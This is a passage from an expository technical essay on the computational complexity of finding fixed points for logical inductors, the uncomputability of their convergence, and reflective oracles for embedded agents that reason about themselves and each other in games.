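If this is right, no trading strategy can reproduce Baigger's map, and the tolerance of 2^(−n) is there to keep the prices rational. The tolerance would become essential if traders could use any computable continuous rule. A trader could then buy f(V) − V shares, where f is Baigger's map, and any prices at which this trader could not profit would have to be a fixed point of f. MarketMaker would still work with a small change, which is to calculate the possible gains ever more accurately, for more and more lists of rational prices, until it found a list for which they were certainly below 2^(−n).

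### How long the search takes

The search always ends, but it may take a long time. If prices are whole numbers of cents, there are 101 candidates for one sentence, 10,201 for two, and more than 10^20 for ten. In LIA, the full algorithm, the number of sentences tends to grow as more traders join, and the tolerance halves every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's running time "abysmal" but do not state it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

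In the worst case, better search methods improve only a little on checking a full grid. Suppose a map from the d-dimensional cube to itself changes its output by at most L times the change in its input, with both changes measured by the coordinate that changes most. We want a point that the map moves by at most ε in every coordinate. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known bound on the number of evaluations of the map is O(L/ε)^(d−1), which is close to the best possible. The exponent is d−1, compared with d for a full grid. For a fixed number of sentences, halving ε multiplies the main term by 2^(d−1).

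Computing even a coarse answer is hard. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound that is exponential in d even when L and the precision are constant and the method may use randomness.

These bounds apply to methods that learn about the map only by evaluating it. MarketMaker also has the trader's formula, which might contain a shortcut. The evidence that the problem is hard even with the formula comes from *PPAD*, a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist. The standard example is a very large network of separate paths, with a program that computes the next and previous stop from any point. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Following the path always works, but it may take exponentially many steps. The walk through doors in Sperner's lemma is a search of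 this kind. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. The problem is PPAD-complete, so such a method would give one for every problem in the class, including finding approximate Nash equilibria of games.

Worst cases may be rare, however. Attias and colleagues study maps of a d-dimensional ball after a small random disturbance. Their search takes expected time 2^O(d)·log(1/ε), whereas the worst-case bound is (1/ε)^O(d). With a tolerance of 2^(−n), the expected time would grow linearly in n rather than exponentially. It would still be exponential in the number of sentences, and they show that this is unavoidable for methods that only evaluate the map. The result also assumes a random disturbance, which LIA's trades lack. Attias and colleagues consider adding one artificially, in a method that follows a path of solutions from an easy map to the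 given one, but that method's running time is again (1/ε)^O(d).

One could instead look for something weaker than a fixed point. Anagnostides and colleagues define a *fixed set* as a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. The four price pairs in the quarter-turn example, which cycle forever, form a fixed set. Finding a fixed set is also PPAD-hard if the set must be small and the precision high. A still weaker target, which is easy to compute, is a probability distribution whose average stays the same when the map is applied to every point. But neither would protect the market. A trader that meets the four price pairs equally often gains an average of 32 cents a day, whichever sentences are true.

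Two preprints from 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, report refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical constraints, takes exponential time. Many hardness results in computer science depend on ETH. None of the fixed-point results above does, because the bounds on evaluations need no assumption and PPAD-completeness is only about how hard problems are relative to one another.

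A separate assumption, PPAD-ETH, is that the path problem takes nearly exponential time. Aviad Rubinstein used it in 2016 to show that finding approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games takes more than polynomial time at some fixed precision. Deng, Li and colleagues extended this result to every fixed precision in games with enough players in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026). They point out that the 3-SAT algorithms reported in the two preprints reduce the exponent only by polylogarithmic factors. PPAD-ETH allows for such factors, so the preprints do not directly contradict it.

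### Whether the hardness applies to MarketMaker

MarketMaker's condition limits a trader's gains, but it is closely related to the subject of the hardness results, which is how far a map moves a point. The condition requires the sum over φ of T(V)[φ]·(W(φ) − V(φ)) to be at most 2^(−n) in every world W. This is a variational inequality, a type of problem that Attias and colleagues treat alongside fixed points, although they work on a ball rather than a cube.

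Suppose a trader buys G(V) − V shares, where G is a continuous map of the cube to itself. The earlier derivation of Brouwer's theorem from the Fixed Point Lemma used such a trader. With a tolerance of 2^(−n) instead of zero, the same steps show that the squared distance between V and G(V) is at most 2^(−n), so G moves V by at most 2^(−n/2). On day 20, for example, MarketMaker would have to find a point that G moves by less than 0.001. If MarketMaker were fast for every strategy, it would therefore quickly find approximate fixed points of every map that strategies can express, including the arithmetic circuits used in proofs of PPAD-hardness.

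This argument doesn't show that LIA's own prices are hard to find, because each day LIA prices one particular mixture, not an arbitrary strategy. The trader based on G has a small weight in that mixture, and many other traders affect the same prices. The mixture could be easier to price than the worst case, or its size alone could make pricing it impractical.

A fast way to find fixed points would not make LIA fast, because Budgeter, which caps each trader's losses, has to consider every combination of truth values compatible with the published sentences. The sentence-by-sentence shortcut doesn't work there, because the published sentences link the truth values together. For practical use, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest restricting the algorithm to a narrow subject area and a limited collection of very fast traders, and using standard approximation methods such as gradient descent to find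 roughly stable prices. They leave open whether the result would learn logical patterns well. The trader whose orders always point at right angles to the line from the centre shows that simple step-by-step methods can move away from the fixed point.

### What no program can compute

Unlimited computing time would remove all of these problems, but there would still be no general way to compute how long a provable sentence's price takes to get close to $1. The price of every such sentence does tend to $1. Let f(φ, ε) be a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, for every provable sentence φ. If the underlying theory can describe computations, as Peano arithmetic can, Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction* shows that no such f is computable for any logical inductor.

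The proof shows that a computable f would give a test for provability, which is known to be impossible. Given a sentence φ, the test runs two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, only the second succeeds, because the price of an unprovable sentence always tends to a limit below $1. Otherwise a trader could exploit the market by selling the sentence at prices ever closer to $1 while keeping its total risk bounded. One search always ends, and which one ends shows whether φ is provable.

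This is consistent with the earlier example of the trader that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day, where the gaps between the price and $1 add up to less than $6,144. That bound implies that the price is 99 cents or less on fewer than 614,400 days after the trader starts. But the calculation uses the day on which the deductive process publishes the sentence, which nobody can compute in advance for an arbitrary sentence. It also limits only the number of low-price days, and the last of them could come at any time.

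The limiting prices are uncomputable for a similar reason. Theorems have a limiting price of $1 and refutable sentences a limiting price of $0. A program that computed every limiting price to within 25 cents could therefore sort all sentences into two groups, one containing every theorem and the other every refutable sentence. A classical result in logic rules out such a program for Peano arithmetic, assuming the theory is consistent. Individual limits can still be computable. For any theorem, the limit is $1.

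The limiting prices are limit-computable, since LIA produces a sequence of prices that converges to them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the limiting prices are not approximable from below, so no program can generate rising lower bounds that converge to each sentence's limiting price.

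## Fixed points for agents that reason about themselves

### Agents inside the world they model

A logical inductor has to price sentences about its own prices. An agent that acts in the world faces a larger version of this problem, because the things it has to predict include its own decisions and other agents' predictions of them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difficulty in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she acts in, so she is smaller than it and cannot store a complete model of it.

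AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works like Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it falls outside the class of things it can model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations. The actions come from an uncomputable agent, so the variant's hypotheses don't cover them. Its predictions can fail to converge if the actions are unfortunate enough. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, adds that nobody knows whether the agent would choose such actions.

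More memory would not remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who must map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders look at the map and then build a different route, so any map will be wrong however much the mapmaker knows.

The same thing happens in games such as Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and each other's source code. If each runs the other to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. Even a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that tells whether any ordinary program stops, would not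 help, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues replace simulation with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs. Its answers are partly random, and the programs can flip coins and consult the oracle themselves. We assume for now that each program eventually outputs 0 or 1. Each query is a question about whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction p. The oracle is reflective if its answers follow three rules.

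- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is always 1, for yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is always 0, for no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

Let L be a program that queries an oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is more than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, another contradiction. So q = 1/2, and L outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability.

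### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point theorem. They write down an answer probability for every query and an output probability for every program, meaning its chance of outputting 1. A half-finished computation counts as a program too. The whole infinite list of numbers is a single point x. A map F sends x to the set of all lists y that meet these conditions:

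- For a query (M, p), the answer probability in y is 1 if M's output probability in x is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
- If M has already stopped with output 0 or 1, its output probability in y is that number.
- If M's next step is an ordinary one, its output probability in y is the one that x gives to the resulting state. If the next step is a coin flip or a query, it is the average over the two possible resulting states, weighted by the odds of the coin or by the answer probability in x.

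A fixed point is a list x that belongs to F(x). Its output probabilities are consistent with one step of computation, and therefore with any number of steps, so they are the programs' true output probabilities. Its answer probabilities then satisfy the three rules.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because the answer has to jump from 0 to 1 at p, and no single value at the jump works for every program. For L, the answer must be 1 with probability 1/2, but for a version of L with threshold 0.8, it must be 1 with probability 0.2. Kakutani's theorem solves this by allowing every value from 0 to 1 at the jump.

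Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, and here there is one dimension for every program and every query. In 1952 Ky Fan extended the theorem to compact convex regions in infinitely many dimensions. Compactness here means that every sequence of lists has a subsequence in which each number converges, which holds because all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. The sets F(x) are convex and never empty. The pairs (x, y) with y in F(x) form a closed set because if M's output probability is above p in the limit of a sequence, it is above p from some stage on, so the answers are 1 from that stage on and also in the limit.

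Garrabrant and colleagues kept the map single-valued by making traders continuous. A reflective oracle needs a sharp threshold because agents use the oracle to find the better of two actions, however small the difference.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. For these programs, the oracle answers as if the probability of running forever were divided in some way between the outputs 0 and 1.

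### From oracles to equilibria and back

Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. Let E be a program that simulates the world with each action and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. It therefore takes the better action, and may choose at random if the two are equally good. The simulated world can contain other agents of the same kind. Each of them makes one query and stops, so there is no infinite loop.

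In Matching Pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the two players' probabilities of choosing heads (action 1), where all of the randomness comes from the oracle. If s₂ is above 1/2, the first player always chooses heads, so the second always chooses tails and s₂ is 0. If s₂ is below 1/2, the first player always chooses tails, so the second always chooses heads and s₂ is 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s₂ = 1/2. Then s₁ must also be 1/2, because otherwise the second player would have a definite best choice. These probabilities form the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

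Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries, and that every equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues also go in the opposite direction, from equilibria to oracles. Take n queries about programs, where each program consults the oracle at most B times and only on those same n queries. They construct a game with one main player for each query (M, p). The player's payoff is M's probability of outputting 1 if it chooses action 1, and p if it chooses action 0, so its equilibrium strategy gives a correct probability for the oracle's answer. A program may repeat a query and needs an independent answer each time, so the game has extra players that are forced to copy the main ones. The total is n(2B + 1) players, or 70 for ten queries and three consultations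 per program. Any method for finding Nash equilibria then finds the oracle's answers to these queries. An ordinary program can therefore compute the answers for a finite set of this kind, although finding even approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete.

### Agents that learn about each other

The agents above know each other's programs, but real players have to learn what the others do. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in a repeated game who each choose the best response to their own beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that the beliefs give positive probability to what the others actually do. This condition is hard to satisfy because the best response to a class of strategies often lies outside the class.

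*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player cooperates or defects in every round. One class contains the strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best responses to beliefs about this class are also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property.

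The solution is the class of all strategies that programs can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. A program can use the oracle to find another program's output probability to any accuracy, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It can combine the predictions of all programs in the class, weighted by its beliefs, and query the oracle again to choose the best action. This best response is itself computed by a program with the same oracle, so it belongs to the class.

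In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues give a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, which they say the 2016 paper lacked. They also explain why an impossibility result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young does not apply. Foster and Young add a small random real number to each payoff, so players in Matching Pennies almost never find both actions exactly equally good and have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues' class contains only countably many strategies and does not allow arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the predictions for programs that never stop so that two actions are exactly equally good.

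Players who don't know the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium, even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two players in Matching Pennies who each believe that any change in how they play will probably end all future reward. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads and loses two thirds of the time. Neither experiments, so they never reach an equilibrium. Players who use Thompson sampling do approach one. They draw an environment at random from their current beliefs, act optimally for it for a while, and then draw again.

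### What can be computed

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program could compute the oracle's answer probability for a question about the program's own behavior, rather than query the oracle, and then do the opposite. Such a program uses no randomness, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

Leike and colleagues call the original existence proof non-constructive because it uses the axiom of choice, but they show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. At each stage k, their program builds a table that gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects the table if their outputs contradict it. If the table is acceptable, the program searches for an acceptable table at stage k+1 that changes each earlier entry by at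 most 2^(−k−1), and it backtracks if there is none. The existence theorem guarantees an infinite chain of acceptable tables. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program backtracks to it only finitely often, and every entry converges.

A fixed-point theorem also guarantees that MarketMaker's search succeeds, but MarketMaker can test a list of prices and stop. The search for an oracle can never rule out having to backtrack. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also show that some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, because an oracle may assign any probabilities to a program that never stops.

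### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. When such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate. It can therefore choose to cooperate, even though classical game theory recommends defecting. The oracle ensures that the agent's hypotheses include worlds containing the agent itself and others like it.

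Wyeth's agent also predicts its own future actions, and plans only one step ahead. He considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly, while the self-predicting agent can learn that it will misbehave there. But the self-predicting agent may also distrust itself without reason. For example, an agent that swims well may never jump into the water, because it isn't sure that it will then choose to swim. Wyeth had a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but he now marks it as broken.

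*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the idea to pure prediction. If every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the other bits follow no computable rule, Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to predict, can fail to learn the repetition. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so the class also contains a hypothesis that uses the repetition rule for every second bit and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others. The predictor's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in the class by only a bounded amount, so the predictor must learn the rule.

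### Which fixed point the agents share

The existence theorem does not determine which fixed point the agents get. Let N be a program that queries the oracle on whether N outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer. N can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the reflective oracle.

The same ambiguity affects games. If both players win a dollar when their pennies match, it is an equilibrium for both to play heads, for both to play tails, or for both to choose at random. Two agents that consult different oracles could expect different equilibria and fail to match. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify.

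One reply is that a single agent predicting itself does not need the assumption. Wyeth and colleagues expect the convergence results to hold even if the agent's environment uses no oracle, as long as the agent's hypotheses include that environment. For several agents, they suggest more speculatively that a shared oracle could represent a common culture, or the common design of subagents within one mind. Wyeth proposes a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle for games between copies, but has not studied it. Agents could also fix one oracle by agreeing to run the same limit-computable search, with the same order of queries and tables, but that order would be an arbitrary convention. None of these replies explains why agents with separate origins would share an oracle, so the results are most convincing for single agents and for copies.

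### Self-reference in logical inductors

As Demski and Garrabrant note, agents with reflective oracles need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Logical inductors are computable and do not know all these consequences, yet they handle similar paradoxes. For each day n, there is a sentence equivalent to "this sentence's price on day n will be below 0.8". By Theorem 4.11.2 of *Logical Induction*, the nth sentence's price on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows.

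Suppose the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many of those days. The sentences for those days would be true, so a trader could buy them for less than 79 cents and eventually collect a dollar for each. If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling. In either case, the trader can keep its risk bounded by waiting for each sentence to be decided before trading another. The same argument works for any margin around 0.8, but not for 0.8 itself, because trading strategies are continuous. Another theorem in the paper implies that the share of these sentences that are true repeatedly returns to nearly 80%.

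The version of L with threshold 0.8 outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.8. The oracle achieves this at once by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor sets definite prices that only approach 0.8.

Traders in the same market all see the same prices, so they don't have to agree on a fixed point separately. But there can still be more than one fixed point to choose from. For example, the sentence "my price on day n will be above 0.5" is true if its price is near $1 and false if its price is near $0. The logical induction criterion seems to allow both, in which case the outcome depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists traders.

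*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, had already applied Kakutani's theorem to sentences of this kind. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The 2013 paper proves that such a language can describe its own probabilities almost perfectly. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the statement that it does has probability 1. The proof maps each assignment of probabilities to the convex set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of this form about the original assignment. It then uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to find a fixed point. At this fixed point, a sentence stating that its own probability is below 0.8 has probability exactly 0.8.

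Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) applies a theorem of the same type to a market whose price is a probability distribution over future observations. The map sends each distribution to the set of distributions under which the trader's bet has the highest expected value. At a fixed point, the bet costs the most it could pay, so the trader cannot profit.
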